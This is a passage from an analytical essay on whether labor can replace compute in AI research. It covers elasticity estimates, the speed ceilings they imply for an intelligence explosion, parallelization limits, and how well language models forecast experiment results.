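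A different way of calculating the price of compute lowers σ to 0.89. A value below 1 makes labor and raw compute gross complements, although the estimate is also compatible with a σ of exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results as qualitatively similar in all versions, with labor and raw compute as substitutes. At 0.89, a 100-fold rise in labor with fixed compute would raise the amount of labor needed to replace a marginal unit of compute about 170-fold, compared with sixfold at 2.58. Whitfill and Wu don't explain how this way of calculating the price differs from their main one or why the main one is better.

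It is unclear which price of compute to use. Whitfill and Wu's main estimate uses cloud providers' rental prices for chips, adjusted for how much computation each chip can do. Companies that buy chips or sign large contracts may pay much less. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used in which year, for example A100s at OpenAI in 2022 and H100s in 2024.

The DeepMind estimate has the best wage data, since the company's accounts give its total spending on staff for 2014 to 2023. OpenAI's accounts do the same for 2016 to 2018. For other companies and years, wages come from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The DeepMind estimate is close to the main estimate, which suggests that poor wage data are not the main problem. But with 11 observations from a single company, it mostly compares two trends, and it uses the same one-third rule.

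Headcounts are also an imperfect measure of research labor because they include sales and operations staff. This doesn't bias the estimate if researchers remain a constant share of employees. But a company that hires salespeople after launching a successful product would appear to have hired researchers.

The version with local wages tries to solve a different problem. Researchers who become more productive may earn more and also use more compute, so wages and compute can rise together without one causing the other. Whitfill and Wu therefore use only the part of the price ratio that they can predict from the general wage level for skilled workers near each company. They assume that this wage level affects a laboratory's mix of labor and compute only by changing the cost of labor. That may be true in any single year, but over a decade a steadily rising local wage is correlated with everything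 else that rose, including the size of training runs. Local wages are also a fairly weak instrument for near-frontier experiments, with a test statistic of 9.9, where economists commonly want at least 10.

### Whether companies minimize costs

All these versions assume that each company has its preferred mix of labor and compute at current prices. Readers of the early version doubted this because skilled researchers are hard to hire quickly and large buyers of chips get discounts. If a company wants more staff than it can hire, its compute per employee will be higher than prices alone would justify. When compute is getting cheaper, this makes the estimate of σ too high. The authors accepted the point and suggested adding each company's earlier headcount to the regression.

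Another objection is that the estimate should use effective compute rather than raw compute. Better algorithms let a laboratory run the same experiment with fewer calculations, so the effective price of an experiment falls faster than the price of chips. If algorithms in the invented example also became 10 times more efficient, effective compute per employee would have risen 1,000-fold after a 100-fold change in effective price, and σ would be 1.5 instead of 2. This correction generally moves an estimate based on raw compute closer to 1. It makes no difference to the version with near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms increase the effective size of the largest run by the same factor.

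The model also treats all labor as the same. A laboratory with twice as many researchers might still need as many experiments per researcher, while one with much better researchers might need fewer. Companies could buy only a limited amount of extra talent between 2014 and 2024, so their spending provides little evidence of how far much more capable automated researchers could replace experiments. The authors agreed that the model left out differences in researcher quality.

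A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings "inconclusive". They think it is still unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with training compute, the question on which the two estimates differ. The spending evidence is therefore compatible with anything from almost no substitution to a lot of it. The estimate of 2.58 deserves little weight as a forecast because it mainly reflects how fast companies increased training compute per employee. The estimate of −0.10 deserves even less because the number of experiments never changes in the data.

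### An estimate from published models

Another way to estimate σ is to compare inputs with results. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, collected 151 computer vision models from papers published between 2012 and 2021. For each model, they recorded its performance at image classification or object detection and the compute used to train it. They estimated each research team's skill with a neural network trained on the researchers' publication records.

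They then compared models from around the same time to see how much of the difference in performance came from skill and how much from compute. To estimate σ, they added a term for how unequal the amounts of the two inputs were. Lopsided combinations should do worse than the separate effects of skill and compute would predict if labor and compute are complements, and better if they are substitutes. The estimates of σ were close to 1, and slightly above it for the tasks with the most data.

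This method doesn't require wages, rental prices or the assumption that companies minimize costs. However, Besiroglu and colleagues counted only the compute for each model's final training run and left out earlier trial runs. Their σ measures how far a skilled team can make up for a smaller model, not how far careful thinking can replace experiments. Their formula is also an approximation that is most accurate when σ is close to 1. The result is a reason to take values around 1 seriously, but it provides little evidence about research at frontier laboratories.

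### Dividing chips between thinking and experiments

When AI systems do the researchers' work, their labor runs on the same chips as experiments, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, affects how a laboratory divides those chips. This removes some of the problems with spending data. A chip costs the same whether it runs automated researchers or experiments, so wages and rental prices no longer matter. A laboratory can also move chips from experiments to automated researchers in days, whereas hiring people takes months.

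Let q be the amount of compute that produces one unit of labor. If automated researchers do all the thinking and the laboratory divides its chips well, the ratio of experiment compute to inference compute is

K/K_inf = (γ/(1 − γ))^σ × q^(σ − 1)

With equal weights (γ = 0.5) and q = 1, experiments and thinking each get half of the chips. Suppose the same amount of thinking then needs only a hundredth as many chips, so that q falls to 0.01. At σ = 2, the share going to experiments drops to about 1 percent, because the laboratory can replace nearly all of them with thinking. At σ = 1, it stays at 50 percent. At σ = 0.5, it rises to about 91 percent. The laboratory still does about 18 times as much thinking as before with the other 9 percent, but puts the rest into experiments because more thinking would be of little use without them.

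An observer could also estimate σ from how a laboratory divides its compute between inference and experiments. If the compute needed for a given amount of thinking falls by a factor of D, and the ratio of inference compute to experiment compute changes by a factor of R, then σ = 1 + ln R/ln D. This makes σ greater than 1 if the ratio rises and less than 1 if it falls.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July launch post for its GPT-5.6 models, gives one of the few public figures relevant to this estimate. It reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference, which means running AI systems that write and debug code for OpenAI's own staff, had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. If coding inference were all of the laboratory's thinking and the formula applied, σ would have to be well above 1.

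Suppose coding inference rose from 0.1 to 10 percent of research compute and everything else was experiments. The ratio of compute used for thinking to compute used for experiments then rose 111-fold. If thinking became 100 times cheaper over the six months, σ is about 2. If it became 10 times cheaper, σ is about 3, and if it became only twice as cheap, σ is almost 8. As a rough guide to the actual fall, OpenAI reports that the cheapest GPT-5.6 model nearly matches the best performance of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on knowledge work at less than half the estimated cost. Even two such steps in six months would imply a σ above 4. Substitution that strong is hard to believe, so the 100-fold increase in coding inference's share probably has other causes.

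One is that the starting share was tiny. It cannot have been above 1 percent, or the later share would exceed 100 percent, and it may have been much lower. An increase from 0.01 to 1 percent would have left 99 percent of research compute for other uses. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on laboratories' spending on inference for research. They assume it is still a small share of total R&D spending compared with staff and experiments.

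Experiments may not have lost any compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.8-fold in six months. If OpenAI's research compute grew at that rate, experiments could have gained about 9 percent more compute even as coding inference's share of research compute rose from 0.4 to 40 percent.

AI systems also became able to do more kinds of work during this time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two effects of better AI on research. Greater efficiency lets the same chips produce more research input, which counts as a fall in price in the formula. Greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. If a model can debug a training system for the first time, the price of having AI do that task falls from infinity to a finite amount, and the laboratory will use chips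 for it even if labor and experiments are strong complements.

Coding agents may also be taking over work from people without changing the number of experiments. The formula leaves this out because it assumes all labor comes from AI systems. The next table is for a laboratory with 1,000 units of compute and a staff that always supplies 1,000 units of labor. The weights are equal, and one unit of compute at first produces one unit of AI labor, which is just too little to justify diverting compute from experiments.

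| AI labor per unit of compute | Share of compute for thinking at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 38% | 75% |
| 100 | 8% | 50% | 99% |

The share of compute going to thinking rises from zero at every σ, because people did all the thinking before and their work used none of this compute. Once the share is just above zero, it can still grow 100-fold or more, even when labor and experiments are complements. Later, as AI labor gets even cheaper, the share peaks and then falls at σ = 0.5, while at σ = 2 it keeps rising until experiments have almost no chips left.

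OpenAI also reports that internal use of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) by AI agents rose about 22-fold over the same six months, far less than the share of research compute did. One possible reason is that researchers moved to larger models that need more compute per token. Another is that the token count covers more of the company, since OpenAI mentions growing use by teams such as sales and finance. OpenAI cautions that these numbers show adoption and do not measure research progress on their own.

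The increase is evidence against the view that σ is well below 1, the set of tasks AI can do is fixed, and AI already does most of the thinking. If all three were true, cheaper thinking would have reduced the share of compute used for thinking. But AI was almost certainly far from doing most of the thinking at OpenAI in early 2026, so we can't infer the size of σ from the figure.

A more informative case would be a change that makes the same model cheaper to run without making it more capable, at a laboratory where AI does nearly all of the research labor. Suppose such a laboratory uses 20 percent of its research compute for thinking when new software makes its automated researchers four times cheaper to run. Once the laboratory has adjusted, the share should be about 11 percent if σ is 0.5, still 20 percent if σ is 1, and 50 percent if σ is 2. These figures assume that the software doesn't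 change the price of experiments, but it might, because many experiments also involve running models to generate training data or to test the models. If experiments became four times cheaper too, their price relative to thinking would not change, and the share would stay at 20 percent whatever the value of σ.

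## Checking an estimate against the speed limit it implies

Laboratories' spending is compatible with an elasticity of substitution (σ) anywhere from almost zero to well above 1. Another way to judge a proposed value is to work out what it implies when cognitive labor is unlimited. If σ is below 1, a laboratory with fixed experiment compute has a maximum speed of progress, however much cognitive labor it adds. Few AI researchers have an opinion about elasticities, but many could say whether unlimited colleagues and today's chips would make their field move 5 or 500 times faster.

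### From an elasticity to a ceiling

In the formula for research effort, F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), the exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, so it is negative when σ is below 1. L^ρ then shrinks toward zero as labor L grows, and research effort approaches γ^(1/ρ) × K, where K is compute. If we measure labor and compute in units that make both equal to 1 today, today's research effort is also 1, and extra labor alone can multiply it by at most γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights (γ = 0.5), this ceiling is 2 at ρ = −1, 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 32 at ρ = −0.2.

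The table shows research effort as a multiple of today's when labor grows and compute stays the same, again with equal weights.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

Ten times the labor speeds up research 2.4-fold if the ceiling on the speedup is about 6-fold, and 3.2-fold if there is no ceiling. A laboratory could therefore gain a lot from its first automated researchers and still know little about where the gains will stop. The ceiling is also very sensitive to σ. Increasing σ from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from 32-fold to about 1,000-fold, and that difference of 0.08 is smaller than the standard error of either of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates.

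These are ceilings on research effort, and the ceiling on the pace of progress may be lower. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the pace depends on research effort raised to a power λ between 0 and 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a 32-fold rise in effort makes progress only 5.7 times faster. The maximum pace also falls over time if ideas get harder to find and compute stays fixed.

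A laboratory that saves money on labor could spend it on more chips. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a speed limit for research with a fixed budget. If s is the share of spending that goes to work AI cannot speed up, and AI becomes infinitely productive at everything else, progress speeds up by a factor of s^(1/ρ − 1). Suppose experiments take half of the budget and thinking becomes free. At ρ = −0.2, the limit is 64 if the laboratory doubles its compute with the money it used to spend on wages, and 32 if it does not.

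### The argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses evidence from other industries to argue that limited compute would stop a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI systems on a fixed stock of chips improve their own algorithms, and each improvement lets them make the next one sooner. Epoch AI notes that, among fields of software, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the pattern doesn't show how far thinking could replace them.

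Epoch AI had no good estimate for AI research, so it used one from US manufacturing. In an early version of their study, Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital there at 0.7. Epoch AI concluded that at this value the feedback loop would die out before algorithms became even ten times more efficient.

Davidson tried to reconstruct the calculation. He rounded ρ to −0.4, which gives a maximum speed of about 6 times today's, or about 5 times with σ at exactly 0.7. He couldn't tell how Epoch AI got from there to a limit on total improvement. A laboratory working at six times today's speed could still pass a tenfold gain in efficiency given enough time. Whether it slows down first depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which data on factories don't measure.

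The value of 0.7 was also generous, because it is at the top of Oberfield and Raval's later range for the whole sector. At the bottom of that range, 0.5, the ceiling is 2, and their estimates for individual plants imply ceilings between 1.3 and 2. If the analogy held at that level, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would at best double the pace of AI research. Some people will find that believable, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that factories are a good guide.

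Evidence from research itself also points to low ceilings. Benjamin Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the counterpart of ρ is about −1 in the median field. However, those estimates come from differences between people on a team, so they measure how far a strong colleague can make up for a weak one. His historical example is closer to the question here. A computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, a task that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. Epoch AI similarly points out that software libraries and AI tools have made programming much easier without causing an explosion of scientific progress.

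Both examples show that making one kind of thinking nearly instant does little while other kinds remain slow. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if all the thinking became nearly instant and only experiments stayed scarce. Benjamin Jones expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all the work in these fields is thinking. He expects a much smaller effect on drug development, where experiments make up much of the work. AI research involves both writing software and running costly experiments, so his framework allows for either a large speedup or a much smaller one.

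### Why AI research might have a higher ceiling

Davidson accepts that the economic estimates of ρ, which he puts between −1.2 and −0.15, imply ceilings from about 2 to 100. He argues that these estimates are a weak guide to AI research and that the true ceiling is probably higher.

One reason is that estimates of σ tend to be higher over long periods than over short ones, and a value of 1 describes long-run economic growth well. This fits Davidson's view that automated researchers would soon reorganize their work around abundant labor. He offers an extreme example to show that labor can in principle replace compute entirely: enough automated researchers could simulate an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. But automated researchers run on chips, and working through the arithmetic in thought would take far more computation than running the experiment. Realistic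 new methods could save compute, but a laboratory would need experiments to find out which of them it can trust.

Davidson objects that economists have observed only small changes in the ratio of labor to capital. This objection is especially strong against a ceiling of 6, since a ceiling is a claim about unlimited labor, but it applies to every value of ρ used in the formula, including values near zero.

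He next argues that factory data show the effect of more workers, while AI may also provide smarter and faster ones. He cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked eight AI researchers to compare a company where everyone is as good as its median researcher with one where everyone is as good as its best. The researchers' median guess was that the second company would progress six times faster.

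The formula shows what this sixfold estimate implies if labor and compute matter equally at the company with median staff and its compute stays fixed. At ρ = −0.4, a sixfold gain is impossible, because even unlimited labor gives only a 5.7-fold gain. At ρ = −0.2, replacing the median staff with the best would have to help as much as multiplying the staff by 100, and at ρ = 0, as much as multiplying it by 36. If the eight researchers are right, either ρ is well above the manufacturing value or more talented staff contribute something that a larger staff cannot.

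These eight guesses are little evidence and may be wrong. Davidson also doesn't make clear whether the respondents assumed fixed compute. Real companies already employ their best researchers and presumably give them the most important decisions, so the gain over today's staff would be smaller than the gain over an all-median staff.

Davidson takes the survey as a reason to raise ρ, but talent could also act like extra compute in the formula. If better researchers learn three times as much from each experiment, the effect is the same as tripling the laboratory's compute, and the ceiling triples whatever ρ is. More efficient algorithms have a similar effect, because they let the same chips run more experiments, unless useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

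The ceiling also depends on whether laboratories favor, as he expects, the sources of progress that make the best use of abundant labor. Researchers might build better software around existing models, for example, or have models generate data that improves the next ones. Even a source that contributes little today can raise the overall pace a lot. Suppose 90 percent of today's progress comes from work that can speed up at most 6-fold, and 10 percent comes from work that speeds up with the square root of labor. If labor for both grows 10,000-fold, the first kind of work contributes about 5 times today's total pace and the second contributes 10 times. The overall pace is then about 15 times today's, well above the ceiling of 6, as long as the second kind of work keeps producing progress.

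Davidson bases his own estimate mainly on the argument that low speed limits are implausible. He considers a limit below 10 times today's speed implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He draws on conversations with AI researchers and on a list of what unlimited labor could do: run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them early, find better ideas and make every part of the software more efficient. Unlimited labor would have few comparable options in a washing machine factory. A limit of 30 times today's speed corresponds to a ρ of about −0.2, so he concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

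Unlimited labor could compress a year of progress at today's pace into two months if the ceiling is 6, or into 12 days if it is 30. Whether 12 days is possible depends on how much compute each item on Davidson's list saves and on whether the savings multiply. If better design cuts the compute needed for a set of experiments by a factor of four, and early stopping cuts the compute for a typical experiment by a factor of three, the combined reduction is 12-fold only if better design hasn't already removed the experiments that researchers would have stopped. Davidson doesn't estimate the individual savings. He admits that a skeptic can accept a low maximum speed, and calls this a viable position that seems worth exploring.

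The choice between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 makes little difference at first, but it starts to matter earlier than Davidson suggests. He puts that point at about five orders of magnitude of labor growth. With 100 times the labor, research effort rises 6-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 10-fold at ρ = 0. With 1,000 times the labor, it rises 10-fold and 32-fold, and a threefold difference in speed is large for someone planning a research budget. Davidson's overall forecast allows for a lot of uncertainty. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that algorithms could improve enough within a year, without new hardware, to be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

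### Equal weights and today's returns

All the ceilings in the table assume that one percent more compute would help today as much as one percent more labor. A commenter on Davidson's post objected that choosing equal weights doesn't establish this. The commenter imagined an AI company with its present computers but only one researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a median employee but thinks a tenth as fast. Someone in that world could put a low σ and equal weights into the formula and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only a few times faster than Bob. But real companies, with ordinary human staff, already make progress far more than a few times faster than Bob would.

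The calculation goes wrong because compute is hardly a constraint for Bob. We can correct it by replacing the weight γ with s, the percentage by which research effort would rise if compute rose by one percent. From the formula, s = γ(K/F)^ρ, and raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

ceiling relative to the present = s^(1/ρ)

If a real company has 1,000 researchers, Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of its labor. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights at the real company, in Bob's world s is only about 0.02, and his ceiling is over 10,000 times his pace. The formula no longer gives an absurd answer, but using it now requires an estimate of s for today's laboratories.

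| Gain in research effort from 1% more compute (s) | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | 16 | 243 |
| 0.50% | 6 | 32 |
| 0.67% | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.87% | 1.4 | 2 |

Davidson replied to the reader that laboratories pay very high salaries and that their researchers keep asking for more compute, so both inputs must be valuable. That rules out values of s close to 0 or 1 but leaves a wide range. The evidence mostly suggests a value above 0.5. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses about two thirds, which at ρ = −0.2 lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who casually guessed that the program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". At ρ = −0.2, that implies an s of about 0.75 and a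 ceiling of about 4, though the extra compute may have included final training runs.

Spending gives another estimate of s, which equals compute's share of the cost when a laboratory buys the best mix of inputs. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes the share 59 percent. Denain and Wu attribute about $4.5 billion of R&D compute to work other than final runs. If experiments took all of it, the share would be 87 percent. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 14 if the share is 59 percent and about 2 if it is 87 percent. These shares overstate s if laboratories cannot hire as many good researchers as they want, since an additional researcher would then be worth more than the salary.

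Davidson's range for ρ depends on the assumption of equal weights. If the ceiling is at least 30, as he believes, the lowest possible ρ is −0.2 with equal weights, −0.12 if s is two thirds, and −0.32 if s is one third. A belief about the maximum speed therefore constrains σ only when combined with an estimate of today's returns to compute.

The reader also objects to what the estimate implies about the past. By the reader's estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labor grew by three or four. If ρ is −0.4, s is 0.5 today, and labor grew 1,000-fold, then s was 0.99 at the start of that period. One percent more labor in the early 2010s would have raised research effort by only 0.01 percent, which is hard to believe. Compute's share of spending should also have fallen since then as compute became abundant, and the reader thinks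 it clearly has not.

Davidson found the objection compelling for raw compute and moved further toward values of ρ above −0.2. The objection is much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has not grown by many orders of magnitude. The reader also suggested an asymmetric model, in which more compute always speeds up research but the gain from more labor levels off at some multiple. Low ceilings could then be correct even though labor was valuable when compute was much scarcer.

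### Limits on dividing the work

Tasks that only people can do can also limit the speed of progress, even when compute is unlimited. This is the limit in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. With the paper's elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, if AI can do half of the tasks and has unlimited compute for them, research can go at most about 6 times as fast as it would with people alone. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times. The limit rises as AI learns to do more tasks, and it disappears if AI can do all of them.

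A limit could remain even then, because a laboratory has to divide the research among its workers. Standard growth models, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, raise research effort to a constant power. If the power is 0.5, every doubling of effort makes progress 41 percent faster, whether from 100 researchers to 200 or from 1 billion to 2 billion.

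In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. He proposes that research also needs "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. The limit is set by whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or this technology.

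Such a limit applies even when labor replaces compute easily. At σ = 2.58 and equal weights, 1,000 times the labor with fixed compute raises research effort about 330-fold, and adding more labor would keep raising it without a ceiling. But if the laboratory can coordinate only 20 times today's effort, the rest is wasted.

Part of the difficulty is that experiments depend on each other. Suppose a project needs 12 rounds, each with three weeks of thinking and a one-week training run, and the result of each round determines what to try in the next. The project takes 48 weeks. If unlimited labor reduces the thinking time to zero, it still takes 12 weeks, so the maximum gain in speed is fourfold. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computer science that the sequential part of a job limits how much faster the whole job can get. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this rule to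 work with AI. More chips would let the laboratory run many such projects at once, but they would not shorten this one unless they also shortened the training runs. Trammell notes that faster chips would help. Better thinking would also help if it let researchers skip rounds. Cutting 12 rounds to 6 would double the maximum gain to eightfold.

Time limits of this kind slow ideas that need large training runs more than ideas that can be tested with small ones, because a large run can take weeks while a small one may finish in hours. An architecture that needs four six-week rounds of testing takes 24 weeks, even if thinking takes no time. In the same period, researchers can do 168 rounds of one-day tests on small tweaks. A laboratory that wants quick results may prefer the tweaks even if it has plenty of chips. But thinking that makes one round unnecessary saves six weeks on the architecture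 and only a day on a tweak.

The other difficulty is coordination. A million automated researchers are useful only if they pursue different plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, under which communication overhead grows with the square of the team's size. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 1,000 form almost 500,000. Automated researchers can avoid some of this overhead because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment records directly. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But he points out that copies of the same model tend to share the same biases, and extra copies add little if they all propose the same experiments.

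The limit may set in gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a growing population of AI researchers could take on the most easily divided tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder to divide for later additions. Each doubling of the number of researchers would then bring a smaller gain than the last.

Nobody knows how close AI research is to such a limit. Trammell thinks a lack of research inputs was usually the bigger constraint in the past, which would explain why the limit has not shown up clearly in historical data. Its future effect depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If the technology improves as fast as research inputs grow, the limit does not affect the feedback loop. If it improves more slowly than inputs grow but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If it improves only fast enough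 to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell adds that AI could also speed up research without extra workers, for instance if each automated researcher becomes better at choosing what to try.

Limits on dividing the work could also distort estimates of σ. If a laboratory adds automated researchers while its compute stays fixed, and the gains level off, σ may be low, or the researchers may be duplicating each other's work or waiting for results. Adding chips of the same speed would help to separate these explanations, because progress should speed up if compute was the constraint but change little if the laboratory cannot divide the work any further.

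## Using prediction to decide which experiments to run

A team that can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to run it. No team can do this reliably, but even rough predictions let a team skip the experiments that are most likely to fail, so labor replaces some of the compute. The more accurate the predictions are, the more compute labor can replace, but ideas that need large experiments benefit only if the predictions are accurate for them too.

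### Testing in order of promise

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models research as a search through a large set of candidate designs, such as all the molecules that might bind to a certain protein. A predictor, which can be a theory, a person's intuition or an AI system, gives each candidate a probability of success, q. Each test costs c, and the first success is worth 1 and ends the search. The best strategy is to test candidates from highest q to lowest, stopping at the first success or when the next candidate's q is below c, because that test would cost more than its expected value.

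Suppose there are ten candidates with an average chance of success of 20 percent, and each test uses compute worth a tenth of the value of a success. The team stops testing at the first success. A predictor that cannot tell the candidates apart gives each of them 20 percent, so the team is willing to test all ten. It runs about 4.5 tests on average and finds a success 89 percent of the time. A better predictor gives two candidates an 80 percent chance and the other eight 5 percent, so the team tests two at most. It runs 1.2 tests on average and succeeds 96 percent of the time.

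Better prediction can also lead to more tests. If the average chance of success is only 8 percent, the weak predictor rates no candidate high enough to justify the compute for a test, so the team tests nothing. A better predictor might give two candidates a 30 percent chance and the rest 2.5 percent. Those two are worth testing, and they give the team a 51 percent chance of finding at least one success, up from zero. Ideas that need large tests are especially likely to go untested under a weak predictor, because an average chance of success doesn't justify the compute.

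When candidates differ in cost and payoff, Agrawal and colleagues would rank them by reservation price, a measure from the economist Martin Weitzman's 1979 search model. If a test costs c and has probability q of yielding a payoff v, its reservation price is v − c/q, where c/q is the average amount spent on such tests per success. Suppose a small tweak costs 0.01 to test and is worth 1 if it works, while a new architecture costs 0.25 and is worth 2. If each has a 10 percent chance of working, the tweak's reservation price is 0.9 and the architecture's is −0.5, so the architecture isn't worth testing. If better prediction identifies a tweak and an architecture that each have a 40 percent chance, their reservation prices are 0.975 and 1.375, so the team should test the architecture first.

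This reversal happens because the search stops at the first success, as it would for a team that needs only one solution. If a laboratory can combine many improvements and ranks them by value per unit of compute, that value quadruples for both, from 10 to 40 for the tweak and from 0.8 to 3.2 for the architecture, so the tweak stays ahead by the same factor.

### Whether results follow a pattern

Earlier results don't help predict later ones in Cunningham's case of independent draws, such as the search for new species. He also describes a case where designs resemble their close neighbors but not more distant designs. The best forecast for a new design then depends only on the nearest tested designs, and a simple formula can calculate it. More intelligence improves forecasts only where a deeper pattern connects distant designs, as in protein folding.

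AI research seems to have such a pattern, at least at small scale. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments from nine research settings, each with its own model, data and metric. They asked Claude Opus 5 to forecast the results of changes that were not in the records it received, and compared it with a nearest-neighbor method, which forecasts from the most similar past experiments in the same records. They scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the changes in the right order and 0 if the forecast order is unrelated to the actual one.

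The language model did better than the nearest-neighbor method in all five settings where it had earlier results from the same setting, scoring 0.90 against 0.78, for example, for training a model with 100 million parameters. The gap was larger when all the records came from other settings, with averages of 0.73 against 0.36. A case from a setting called Nanochat shows why. Variants of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, had mostly improved results in several other settings, so the nearest-neighbor method predicted that a Muon variant would improve results in Nanochat too. But Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the change made the model worse. The language model predicted almost exactly how much worse, even without any records, presumably because it took the existing recipe into account.

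### What screening saves

Suppose 5 percent of a laboratory's ideas would succeed if tested, so it needs 20 tests per success on average. A predictor passes 80 percent of the good ideas and 20 percent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 50 are good and 950 are bad. The laboratory tests the 40 good ideas and 190 bad ones that pass, which comes to about 5.8 tests per success, but it misses the other 10 good ideas.

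In general, if b is the share of ideas that are good, h the share of good ideas that pass and f the share of bad ideas that pass,

tests per success = 1 + (1 − b)/b × f/h

The reduction in tests per success depends on the ratio f/h, so a strict screen can be better than a lenient one even if it rejects more good ideas. The reduction is smaller when good ideas are more common. If half of all ideas are good, the same predictor reduces tests per success only from 2 to 1.25.

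Losing a fifth of the good ideas matters little when the laboratory can easily generate more. With 1,250 ideas instead of 1,000, it would have 50 good ones left after screening, as many as there were among the original 1,000. The loss is serious when good ideas of a certain kind are rare. A laboratory that comes up with one outstanding architecture in ten years has a one-in-five chance of discarding it without a test, and would probably never find out.

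Screening also makes compute more valuable. Each test brings 0.17 successes on average instead of 0.05, so the laboratory gains about 3.5 times as much from an extra unit of compute. This is why Agrawal and colleagues regard prediction and testing as complements, and warn that better prediction may achieve little without investment in testing capacity.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Most studies of such forecasts use pairs of ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs from conference papers that had compared two methods on the same benchmarks, for example two ways of getting around a model's safety training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, let it search older papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's training data. It picked the better-performing idea in 77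 percent of the test pairs. A forecast counted as correct only if the system picked that idea with the pair shown in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25 percent.

The system was right on 29 of 45 pairs about language processing, and the majority vote of five specialists was right on 22. The gap is only seven pairs, and counting just the specialist who did best on each topic raises the human score to 27. The specialists also spent an average of nine minutes on each forecast, far less than a laboratory would spend on a large test.

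Journals and conferences rarely publish failed ideas, so Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and its baseline. It got 21 right, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accuracy on a much larger test set. On 18,438 pairs of solutions to machine-learning problems, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked the better one 61.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8 percent.

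These accuracies translate roughly into savings. A screen that passes 77 percent of good ideas and 23 percent of bad ones would rank a good idea above a bad one 77 percent of the time, if ties are broken at random. The table applies this to a laboratory where 5 percent of ideas are good.

| Accuracy on pairs | Where it comes from | Tests per success | Good ideas lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Coin flips | 20 | 50% |
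| 61.5% | Zheng and colleagues | 12.9 | 38.5% |
| 63.6% | Wen and colleagues, unpublished ideas | 11.9 | 36.4% |
| 77% | Wen and colleagues, published ideas | 6.7 | 23% |
| 80% | The screening example | 5.8 | 20% |

So the example's predictor is slightly better than the best result for published ideas and much better than the results for new ones. Even the weaker forecasts would let researchers skip more than a third of the tests.

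### Forecasting how much an idea helps

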